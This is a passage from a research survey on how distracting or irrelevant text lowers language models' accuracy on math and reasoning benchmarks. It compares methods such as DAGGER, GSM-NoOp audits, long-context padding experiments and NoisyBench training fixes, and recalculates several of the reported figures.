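| Sister's lollipops | 18 | Yes |
| Eaten by Jean | 2 | No |
| Left over | Jean's lollipops − eaten by Jean | No |
| Eaten by Mimi each day | 3 | Yes |
| Lollipops per bag | 2 | No |
| Bags | Left over ÷ lollipops per bag | No |

The program starts at the final node and traces back through the nodes it depends on, which gives (30 − 2) ÷ 2 = 14. Gemma 3 12B with chain of thought added the store's and the sister's lollipops to Jean's and answered 48. Qwen 3 8B generated several interpretations of the problem, added only the sister's lollipops to Jean's and answered 23.

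The program does not use the distractor marks. If the model marked the sister's lollipops as a distractor but still included them in a sum, the program would add them. The marks can only help by influencing what the model writes next, since the model labels each number before writing the operations that could use it.

### Training in two stages

The supervised stage used 3,000 problems, half from SOMADHAN, a set of Bangla word problems, and half from a Bangla translation of NuminaMath. GPT-4.1 wrote the target graphs, and the researchers kept only those that produced the correct answer. They added no distractors, so the problems averaged only 0.21 irrelevant quantities each.

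The reinforcement learning stage used 3,000 more NuminaMath questions with their final answers and an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them, and calculates how each compares with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute.

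GRPO often uses many samples per question because each answer's score depends on the others in its group, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question. Al Nazi and colleagues sampled eight. They also dropped the original algorithm's penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a more recent method for math training, drops it too.

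DAGGER's reward for each graph is

reward = 0.5 × (valid format) + 0.5 × (program runs) + 1 × (correct answer)

where each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. A valid graph needs at least three nodes, so the model can't just write the answer as a single node.

Suppose all eight graphs for a question are valid and run, but only two give the correct answer. Those two score 2 and the other six score 1. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct graphs have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

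After the supervised stage, the model's graphs had valid formats and ran in most cases. The 0.5-point reward terms were therefore usually the same across a group and canceled out when GRPO subtracted the group's average, so the training signal came mainly from whether the answer was correct. The reward does not depend on whether the distractor marks are right.

### Accuracy and tokens

The table gives accuracy on each benchmark and the average number of tokens per problem over all 4,935 problems, about three quarters of which contain distractors.

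| Method | MGSM, clean | MGSM, distracted | MSVAMP, clean | MSVAMP, distracted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chain of thought | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 | 599 |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph prompt, no training | 60.4 | 47.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 | 316 |
| Gemma 3 12B, supervised stage only | 70.0 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 334 |
| DAGGER 12B, both stages | 78.4 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 359 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning-trained | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 | 3,128 |
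| Gemma 3 4B, chain of thought | 54.8 | 26.3 | 60.7 | 28.8 | 700 |
| DAGGER 4B, both stages | 54.8 | 31.4 | 70.3 | 42.9 | 349 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning-trained | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 | 3,140 |

Compared with Gemma 3 12B using chain of thought, DAGGER 12B closed 43% of the gap on MGSM and 77% on MSVAMP (calculated from the table). On clean problems, it gained 1.6 points on MGSM (four problems) and 6.5 on MSVAMP. Its compute multiple was 0.6, so it used fewer tokens. Distractors still lowered its accuracy by 14.4 points on MGSM and 12.0 on MSVAMP.

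How DAGGER compares with Qwen 3 8B depends on the benchmark. On distracted MSVAMP problems, the two scored almost the same, at 66.8 and 66.9. On MGSM, DAGGER was 6.5 points behind with distractors and 9.6 points behind without them. The overall averages, 69.4 for DAGGER and 71.4 for Qwen, are closer than the MGSM scores because distracted MSVAMP problems make up 60% of the total. If the four test sets counted equally, DAGGER would trail by 4.6 points.

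The 4B version gained much less, closing 18% of the gap on MGSM and 44% on MSVAMP. Its overall accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 67.1% for Qwen 3 4B. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain minimum size to write well-formed graphs reliably.

### What each part contributes

Asking a model for a graph without training it to produce one can lower its accuracy. With the graph prompt alone, Gemma 3 12B lost 16.4 points on clean MGSM problems and 6.6 on distracted ones. On MSVAMP, it gained 1.9 points on clean problems and 12.4 on distracted ones, which closes 53% of the gap. MGSM problems usually need more steps, so their graphs are longer and leave more room for mistakes.

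Part of that MSVAMP gain may come from the prompt's worked example about a girl selling her pens, which marks three numbers as distractors, including how many pens a boy owns. The chain-of-thought prompt had five worked examples, none with distractors. One adds a girl's chocolates to her sister's, the same kind of addition that Gemma wrongly made in the lollipop problem. A chain-of-thought prompt with a distractor example would have been a stronger baseline, since a single such example recovered about a fifth of Codex's lost accuracy in 2023.

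The supervised stage raised accuracy on all four sets but left clean MGSM accuracy 6.8 points below chain of thought. Reinforcement learning then added 8.4 points on clean MGSM problems and 7.2 on distracted ones, and 2.0 points on clean MSVAMP problems and 1.4 on distracted ones. The gap between clean and distracted accuracy therefore grew from 13.2 to 14.4 points on MGSM and from 11.4 to 12.0 on MSVAMP, so reinforcement learning improved the model's general problem solving but not its ability to ignore distractors.

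Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage gave no overall gain. Weighting its scores on the four sets as the paper does gives 61.5% for the 12B model, against 61.7% for the untrained graph prompt. Al Nazi and colleagues explain that the supervised stage teaches a model to write valid graphs that run, so that reinforcement learning can then focus on interpreting the problem correctly. In *GanitLLM*, Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar describe a related problem in Bangla math more generally, where standard reinforcement learning recipes collapse because too few attempts earn a reward.

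To test the distractor marks in the graphs, the researchers repeated the supervised stage without them. On MSVAMP, the marks made almost no difference to clean accuracy (76.8% with them and 76.2% without, for the 12B model). On problems with distractors, they raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4% for the 12B model and from 39.5% to 42.4% for the 4B model.

Measured against chain of thought, the 12B model closed 50% of the gap without the marks and 71% with them, so most of the gain came from the graph format, the training or both. The effects of format and training can't be separated because the study has no version of Gemma trained on the same problems with ordinary written solutions.

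### Other structured prompts on GPT-4.1

Al Nazi and colleagues also compared four prompting methods on GPT-4.1, without training. Program of thoughts is much like the program prompting that Shi and colleagues tested. Graph of thoughts uses about six model calls to explore several partial solutions and combine them. The table gives accuracy on distracted problems.

| Prompting method | MGSM, distracted | MSVAMP, distracted | Calls per problem |
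|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.9 | 63.2 | 1 |
| Program of thoughts | 56.0 | 49.6 | 1 |
| Graph of thoughts | 66.8 | 58.6 | about 6 |
| DAGGER graph prompt | 69.2 | 65.2 | 1 |

Program of thoughts did worst, although about 95% of its programs ran without errors. A program that runs can still add the wrong numbers, so moving the arithmetic out of the model isn't enough to prevent distraction.

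The graph prompt beat chain of thought by 4.3 points on MGSM and 2.0 on MSVAMP. These leads are small compared with the effect of changing the chain-of-thought prompt. On clean English MGSM problems, GPT-4.1 scored from 78.4% to 89.6% across four chain-of-thought prompts, and the best one had no worked examples. The graph prompt scored 89.2%, 10.8 points above the weakest of these prompts and 0.4 below the strongest. The paper gives no clean Bangla scores for GPT-4.1, so it's impossible to calculate how much of the accuracy lost to distractors the graph prompt recovered.

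### How distractors change the token count

Reasoning-trained models wrote far more when problems contained distractors. Qwen 3 8B's average output rose from 2,074 to 3,662 tokens on MGSM (1.8 times as many) and from 1,802 to 3,534 on MSVAMP (2.0 times). Gemma 3 12B with chain of thought wrote 13% to 18% more. DAGGER's output grew by 26% on MGSM and 50% on MSVAMP because it has to write a node for each distractor it lists.

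Qwen's token totals would probably be higher without the study's limit of 7,168 tokens per answer. On one problem, Qwen 3 8B reached the limit without answering. The Bangla text says Pancho walks 20 miles a day, then says he walks 10 miles "except for weekends", but the expected answer assumes he walks 10 miles on weekend days. The contradiction is in the translated problem, not in the added sentences about how long his walks take.

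DAGGER's output length also tracks the number of operations a problem needs more closely than Qwen 3 8B's does. Among correctly solved clean MSVAMP problems, the number of operations explained 60% of the variation in DAGGER's token count, compared with 1.5% for Qwen 3 8B. With distractors, the figures were 43% and 0.5%.

Other studies show that the effect on reasoning length depends on the kind of irrelevant text. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell as more distractors were added to simple problems. Rodionov and colleagues put long unrelated passages before the problem and found that reasoning got shorter. In one model, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it, where the model checks its work, shrank by 36%.

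### How much compute DAGGER saves

Token counts overstate how much compute DAGGER saves, because its 12B model is larger than Qwen 3 8B and uses more compute per token. If compute per token is proportional to model size, Qwen 3 8B uses about 5.8 times as much compute per problem as DAGGER 12B, although it uses 8.7 times as many tokens. Qwen 3 4B uses about 2.9 times as much compute as DAGGER 12B, and its overall accuracy is only 2.3 points lower.

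Training also uses compute, but only once. The reinforcement learning stage generated about 96,000 graphs (3,000 questions, eight graphs each, four passes). If training on a graph takes three times the compute of writing one, the two training stages together used as much compute as writing about 420,000 graphs. DAGGER saves the equivalent of about 4.8 graphs per question compared with Qwen 3 8B, so it would save as much compute as its training used after roughly 87,000 questions. This estimate excludes the compute GPT-4.1 used on the training graphs.

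### Limits of the comparison

DAGGER and the reasoning-trained models start from different base models, so the study can't show how graph training would affect Qwen 3, or how well Qwen 3 would perform with its thinking mode off. Testing either would make it clearer whether the graphs replace long reasoning or just improve a weaker model.

The problems are also limited to elementary arithmetic. The graph format needs a fixed sequence of calculations with one answer, so it may not work for algebra, geometry or proofs. All the distractors involve quantities or events, and the benchmark has no irrelevant descriptions without numbers. Only one person did the human review, which may explain why the sentence about 15 more children passed.

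In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a separate set of Bangla school problems for grades 6 to 8, two strong models lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems had two distractors. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), Paul, Karim and colleagues produced a larger Bangla set that includes a distracted version of each of 1,318 grade-school problems, and had six translators correct the machine translations. They tested six open models but not DAGGER, which so far has been scored on problems with distractors only in the benchmark its own developers built.

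## Are reasoning-trained models still misled by irrelevant information?

Yes, but it depends on the kind of irrelevant information. The strongest models seem to handle one stray clause in a short math problem well. Many reasoning-trained models still lose accuracy when a long unrelated text comes before the problem or the distractor looks relevant to the question. None of the studies behind these findings tested a model released since mid-2026.

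### One added clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, the best-known test of this kind, in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can change, generated 50 versions of each, and then added a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning-trained models, both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

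The table gives accuracy for some of the 25 models in the study, all of which lost accuracy.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Clean | Distracted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | No | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

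The two reasoning-trained models did better than the rest, but o1-mini lost nearly as much accuracy as GPT-4o. Even o1-preview made mistakes that look elementary. One problem was to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and it included the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90.

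Worked examples mostly failed to help. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, which showed the steps the model needed. Most models' accuracy barely changed, though a few of the weaker ones improved a lot. In another test, the eight examples were other GSM-NoOp problems with solutions that didn't use the irrelevant statements. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

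### Was the clause really irrelevant?

Another explanation is that the models had some reason to use the added statements. Someone who reads that five of Oliver's kiwis are undersized might wonder whether to leave them out of the count, because math problems rarely mention such details unless they matter.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where Mirzadeh works, did not release the GSM-NoOp problems, so the team built its own. Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then labeled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and found only 117 (12.4%) to be irrelevant.

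| Kept as truly irrelevant | Rejected as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A store takes 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors (the order in the problem is too small) | Officials later ruled that 3 of Qasim's baskets were worth 2 points, not 3 |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later period) | The items were on sale last month for €12 each |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |

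With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the 2024 study. On the 117 clauses that passed the audit, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The post concludes that the models were making a reasonable guess about unclear instructions.

The test has only 117 problems, so 2 points is two or three wrong answers. If a model scores about 95%, chance alone moves its score by about 2 points in either direction, so a true loss of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Even that loss would be far smaller than GPT-4o's 31.8-point loss in the original study.

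Opus 4.6 also audited the same clauses and kept 36% of them, or about 340, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was low, with a κ of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but κ couldn't have exceeded about 0.40 because they kept such different shares. If κ measures the decision to keep or reject, both auditors kept roughly 100 of GPT-5.5's 117 clauses (calculated from the reported figures), so they seem to differ mainly in how strict they are. The loss of accuracy was also indistinguishable from zero on Opus's larger set, which makes the small sample less of a worry.

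A more serious problem is that the filter may have kept the easiest cases. A clause about last month's sale price closely resembles the one about last year's prices in Liam's problem, which clearly asks what he should pay now. If the auditor would have rejected Liam's clause too, it was discarding some irrelevant clauses because they are easy to mistake for relevant ones. The post interprets the close match between the models' errors and the ambiguity labels as a sign that the models respond sensibly to what a clause says. But the errors would follow the same pattern if the same clauses mislead both the auditor and the models it audits. Having people solve the problems would help settle this, because a clause that misleads most careful readers isn't really a distractor.

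Even so, the audit gives reason to doubt GSM-NoOp's headline figure. The more lenient auditor rejected nearly two thirds of the rebuilt clauses, and almost all of the accuracy loss came from clauses like the rejected ones. Without the data, it is impossible to check whether the original clauses were equally unclear.

Reasoning training also doesn't explain the audit's results. GPT-4o is not a reasoning-trained model, and the team tested the version that was current when the 2024 study came out. It lost 31.8 points in that study but showed no clear loss on the audited problems, so the change came from the problems.

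If a truly irrelevant clause lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points at most, a fix can recover almost nothing. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information could also make things worse when the clause is ambiguous. For example, a model that ignored the ruling on Qasim's baskets would get his score wrong if the person asking meant it to count.

Other evidence on short problems is mixed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the GSM-IC problems with the hardest kind of distractor, whose topic, characters and number sizes all match the problem. Their accuracy hardly changed with the amount of reasoning. But the smaller, reasoning-trained Qwen 3 8B lost 14 to 18 points on the Bangla problems, some of which were unclear.

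### When a simple question has hard distractors

The same study also includes short problems that do mislead strong reasoning-trained models. Each question starts with something like "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In between are one to five distractors, either math statements (about probabilities, for example) or snippets of Python code that suggest another way to count. There are 2,500 questions of each type.

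The study tested nine models from 2025: three Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series, Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. It varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled test, the prompt gave the model a budget of reasoning tokens and told it to use all of them. In the natural test, the study sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the longest. Every question contributes one answer to each length group, so the long group doesn't contain harder questions than the short group.

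With little or no reasoning, the models solved nearly all the questions that had math distractors. As Claude Opus 4's reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both tests. With Python distractors in the controlled test, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from about 70% accuracy in its shortest answers to about 30% in its longest, with five math distractors in the natural test.

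OpenAI's models were much steadier on the math distractors and stayed above 92% in every test. They tended to write less on these questions, which may be part of the reason.

The models' written reasoning suggests how they go wrong. They often got distracted, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and answered wrongly. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, much as Codex used the rent in Lucy's problem in 2023.

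In the natural test, longer answers were more often wrong, but a model that is already confused may write more, so the length could be a symptom of the confusion. The controlled test is better evidence that length itself does harm, because the researchers set the reasoning budget. R1's steep drop didn't appear in that test, but all three Claude models still lost accuracy. Telling a model to use its whole budget could also push it to look for complications that aren't there, so the researchers ran another version in which they told the models that they didn't need to use it all. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the math distractors as they reasoned for longer.

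The type of distractor made a big difference. When the researchers filled the gap with claims about cognitive biases, philosophical remarks about the essence of an apple, or statements about language models agreeing with users, the largest loss was about 2 points. GSM-IC's distractors also had little effect. The researchers suggest this is because those distractors are simple facts that resemble the question, while the study's own math distractors are harder than the question they surround.

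In one experiment, adding more distractors raised accuracy, most clearly for o3. The questions were trivial but looked like famous puzzles. One mentions the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. The extra distractors apparently helped by making the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

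The study also had models predict students' grades from their habits, a task closer to real data. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with grades (0.73), and some other habits had little or none. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 example students with their grades corrected this, and in most models it also stopped predictions from getting worse with longer reasoning. Worked examples may therefore still help reasoning-trained models when the hard part is telling which information matters.

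### Long unrelated text

Rodionov and colleagues (2026) tested irrelevant text that is long but easy to recognize. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, before each problem. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench (400 olympiad-level math problems with short answers) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table gives accuracy with and without the plays, and the change in reasoning tokens (calculated from the paper's averages).

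| Model | Math, clean | Math, after Shakespeare | Tokens | Science, clean | Science, after Shakespeare | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% | 85.1 | 82.1 | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% | 84.1 | 82.6 | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% | 78.3 | 57.6 | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% | 89.6 | 89.6 | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% | 81.6 | 78.0 | −31% |

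Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons and stayed the same in the other. On math, the average loss was 5.7 points. On science, four of the models lost 2.0 points on average, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7. Each math score has a standard error of about 2 points, so any one of the smaller losses could be due to chance, but losses in nearly every comparison are unlikely to be.

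The subject of the irrelevant text didn't seem to matter. On math, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5 with olympiad lemmas and their proofs and 64.0 with Shakespeare's plays, while Qwen3.5 scored 68.0 and 67.8. The length of the text mattered more. On easier math problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens cut Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18%, and much longer passages cut it by about half.

The researchers ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without the plays, using two of the models. Accuracy fell mainly on the problems of medium and high difficulty.

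### Why the reasoning gets shorter

The models still identified the right problem to solve. Qwen3 32B mentioned the plays only briefly in its reasoning and dismissed them as irrelevant, but it wrote about 31% less than it did without them (calculated from the paper's averages).

Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, when a model normally checks its work. To find out whether the irrelevant text causes this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3 32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. Only the text before the problem differed between runs. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with nothing added, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often starts a second check, appeared in 11% of the continuations with nothing added and in 5%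 with 16,000 irrelevant tokens.

The irrelevant text also made the model more confident. When asked to rate its confidence in the same partial solutions, Qwen3 32B gave its top rating 62.0% of the time with nothing added to the prompt and 90.4% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens added.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much, however. When an unrelated question and answer came first in the same conversation, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the science questions, and its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. Models probably do some unnecessary checking on easier questions.

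Irrelevant text shortens output most in reasoning-trained models. On 500 math problems, a long irrelevant passage shortened Qwen3.5's output by 53% with thinking on and by 19% with thinking off. In Olmo 3, an open model family with both ordinary and reasoning-trained versions, reasoning training raised accuracy on the same problems but did not make the model less sensitive to irrelevant text. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the ordinary 7B version fell from 91.2% to 89.8%, and the reasoning-trained version fell from 95.2% to 93.2%. The reasoning-trained version's drop was larger by three problems, but it still scored 3.4 points higher.

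### Getting the lost accuracy back

Rodionov and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was a prompt that demands maximum effort and asks the model to write out every step and rejected idea. On problems placed after the Shakespeare passage, it raised Gemma 4's math score from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen3.5's from 67.8% to 70.5%, closing 68% and 40% of the gap, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 64.0% to 61.8%. With 400 problems, changes of this size could partly be chance. The prompt did little to restore the shortened reasoning. Gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more tokens both with and without the passage, so the passage still cut its reasoning in half.

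The second remedy was to make the model recheck its work. The researchers took the reasoning that two models had written with the plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end, and let them continue, either with the plays still in the prompt or with the plays removed. The gap closed is again calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Math, clean | Math, after Shakespeare | Check again, plays kept | Check again, plays removed |
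|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.3 (23%) | 71.8 (84%) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 68.5 (10%) | 69.3 (22%) |

Checking again recovered more accuracy when the irrelevant text was removed, which agrees with the results for rewriting and filtering on older models. Gemma's total reasoning was 1.3 times as long with the plays kept and 1.6 times as long with them removed, so some of the advantage of removing them may come from more thorough checking. Checking again with the plays kept improved the two models' accuracy very little.

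The third remedy, the fine-tuning of a 7B Olmo model described earlier, almost stopped irrelevant text from shortening the model's reasoning. Before the training, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare cut the average reasoning from 2,671 to 1,908 tokens. Afterward, the average was 2,869 tokens without the Shakespeare and 2,806 with it.

Accuracy recovered less completely than reasoning length. After the plays, the trained model was still 2.3 points less accurate than on clean problems, compared with 3.1 points before training. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation instead, the gap was 6.3 points, slightly larger than the 5.4 points before training, even though the model now wrote almost as much as it did on clean problems. So shorter reasoning can't fully explain the lost accuracy. A model can learn to write as much as usual but still check its work less well.

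The fine-tuning does not appear to have damaged the model in other ways. Its score rose from 42.6% to 43.1% on GPQA Diamond and from 49.2% to 54.2% on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of academic subjects. The training covered 8.24 billion tokens and took about a day on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Real uses may differ from these tests, since few people put Shakespeare's plays before a math problem. However, AI agents that work for hours do accumulate documents, tool outputs and failed attempts unrelated to the current step. Rodionov and colleagues chose the plays partly because they are so obviously irrelevant, and say the effect still needs to be tested in realistic settings.

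### Distractors written to look relevant

Hard negatives instead make models reason at greater length, but accuracy still falls. *Lost in the Noise* also tested whether the extra reasoning helps. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared accuracy across the groups, as in the natural test with the fruit questions.

Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and BBEH-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems. They were more accurate on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, and TauBench-Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model tested.

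This pattern has the same weakness as in the fruit questions, because a model that has fallen for a hard negative may write more as a result. It still suggests that simply allowing more reasoning tokens is a poor remedy. Hard negatives make answers both longer and less accurate, so whoever runs the model pays more for worse results. With long unrelated text, the model writes less and loses accuracy because it skips checks, so a remedy for one problem could easily make the other worse.

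Ambiguity may explain some of the losses here too, since a distractor that looks relevant may sometimes be relevant. It can't explain all of them, because Qwen3 8B lost about 30 points on Hong and colleagues' medical questions, whose distractors had passed a human check. The model answered those questions without writing any reasoning, but the red-herring tests in *Wrong and More Confident* suggest that reasoning alone might not have helped much.

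## Which fixes still help a reasoning-trained model?

Training helps most, and in the main study that compares fixes, reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning. Prompting and automated prompt optimization recover little of the lost accuracy. The gains from reinforcement learning are large for a weak 8B model but only a few percent for the largest model trained, which has about 30B parameters. The size of these gains is uncertain because the study's averaging method lets one very low score dominate the result.

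### Eleven benchmarks and three kinds of distractor

The comparison comes from *Lost in the Noise*, whose benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 2,766 questions from 11 existing test sets:

- Answering from documents: SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 (competition math).
- Alignment, meaning whether the model avoids harmful or biased answers: BBQ and two sets of questions about self-awareness and survival instinct.
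- Tool use: TauBench Retail and TauBench Airline, in which the model serves a simulated customer.

Each question has a clean version and three with distractors. The first adds 100 randomly chosen documents, the second adds 20 unrelated chats, and the third adds a hard negative. MultihopRAG and the other document sets already came with hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the rest. The distractors come before the question, and most are longer than 12,000 tokens.

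The table gives each model's average over the 11 sets.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
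| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

All seven models lost accuracy with every kind of distractor, and each lost the most with hard negatives. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 74.8 to 25.2 on TauBench Retail, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA.

Among six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, larger ones lost less accuracy to distractors, but the 14B and 32B models did about equally well. Giving a model tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores on clean questions and lowered them on ones with distractors. The researchers suggest that a model with tools relies on whatever text it receives, so an early mistake carries over into later steps.

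Some of the hard negatives may be relevant to the question. In one BBQ question, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the model has to say who strictly obeys their husband. The expected answer is that there isn't enough information, but the model chose Noor. Judging by its reasoning, the added text tells stories about the same people, including one in which Noor accepts her husband's view. That story is weak evidence for the model's answer, but it does bear on the question.

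The researchers used a language model to check that the hard negatives didn't change or reveal the answers, and removed 2.7% of the samples. The audit of rebuilt GSM-NoOp problems rejected a far larger share, so this check may have missed some flawed samples. On BBQ, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. The paper attributes these drops to random distractors, but random documents lowered the two scores by only 4 and 6 points.

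### Why one score can dominate the average

The averages in the table are harmonic means. For 11 scores,

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/score₁₁)

A score near zero has a large reciprocal, which can outweigh all the others. With random documents, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 1.7 on TauBench Retail and between 9.2 and 71.0 on the other sets. The reciprocal of the Retail score makes up 62% of the sum in the formula. Most Retail scores are multiples of 1/115, which suggests that the set has 115 tasks and that the model solved two of them.

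The paper's headline claim of a drop of up to 80% depends on the same effect. With hard negatives, this model fell from 32.4 to 6.3, and its Retail score was 0.8, or about one task. With an ordinary mean, the fall is from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. Using the ordinary mean shrinks Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with hard negatives less, from 38% to 29%.

The averaged scores also measure different things. For most sets, the paper uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A model could therefore still get a high score even if a distractor misleads it seven times out of eight. For TauBench, the paper uses pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is much stricter.

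The paper sets k to 8 unless a benchmark defines its own value. With k at 8, random guessing would score 90% on GPQA, which has four options per question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 30.0 on the clean questions, so either k was smaller or the model kept repeating the same wrong answers. Either way, these scores aren't comparable with the single-answer accuracies from other studies.

### The fixes compared

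The researchers tested four kinds of fix, including a prompt called Corpus-in-Context, which is designed to help a model find and use the relevant passages in a very long input.

Context engineering means having a model improve the instructions and notes that go into the prompt. The study used three such tools:

- GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) revises the wording of the prompt over several rounds.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a growing set of notes from earlier problems.
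- ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) builds a structured playbook of up to 80,000 tokens.

Gemini 3 did the revising for all three tools, but the paper's chart shows only limited gains even with this newer model. According to the researchers, the tools removed only part of the distracting text and sometimes discarded information the task needed. Rewriting had a similar weakness on medical questions.

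Both kinds of training used the NoisyInstruct training set, which comes in sizes from 4,500 to 4.5 million examples. Some examples contain only a question, while others add a distractor, a hint or both. A hint is a passage that helps without giving the answer. For a problem about two lines tangent to a parabola, the hint explains that the slopes are the two roots of a quadratic equation and that the answer depends only on their sum.

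The supervised fine-tuning trained models to write the answer along with the useful reference. The first version of reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and valid formatting. It used GRPO, the algorithm also used to train DAGGER, and sampled three answers per question.

The second version added the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model writes the information it found useful in a marked section of its output, and a second model compares that section with the hint. If they match, the answer gets an extra reward.

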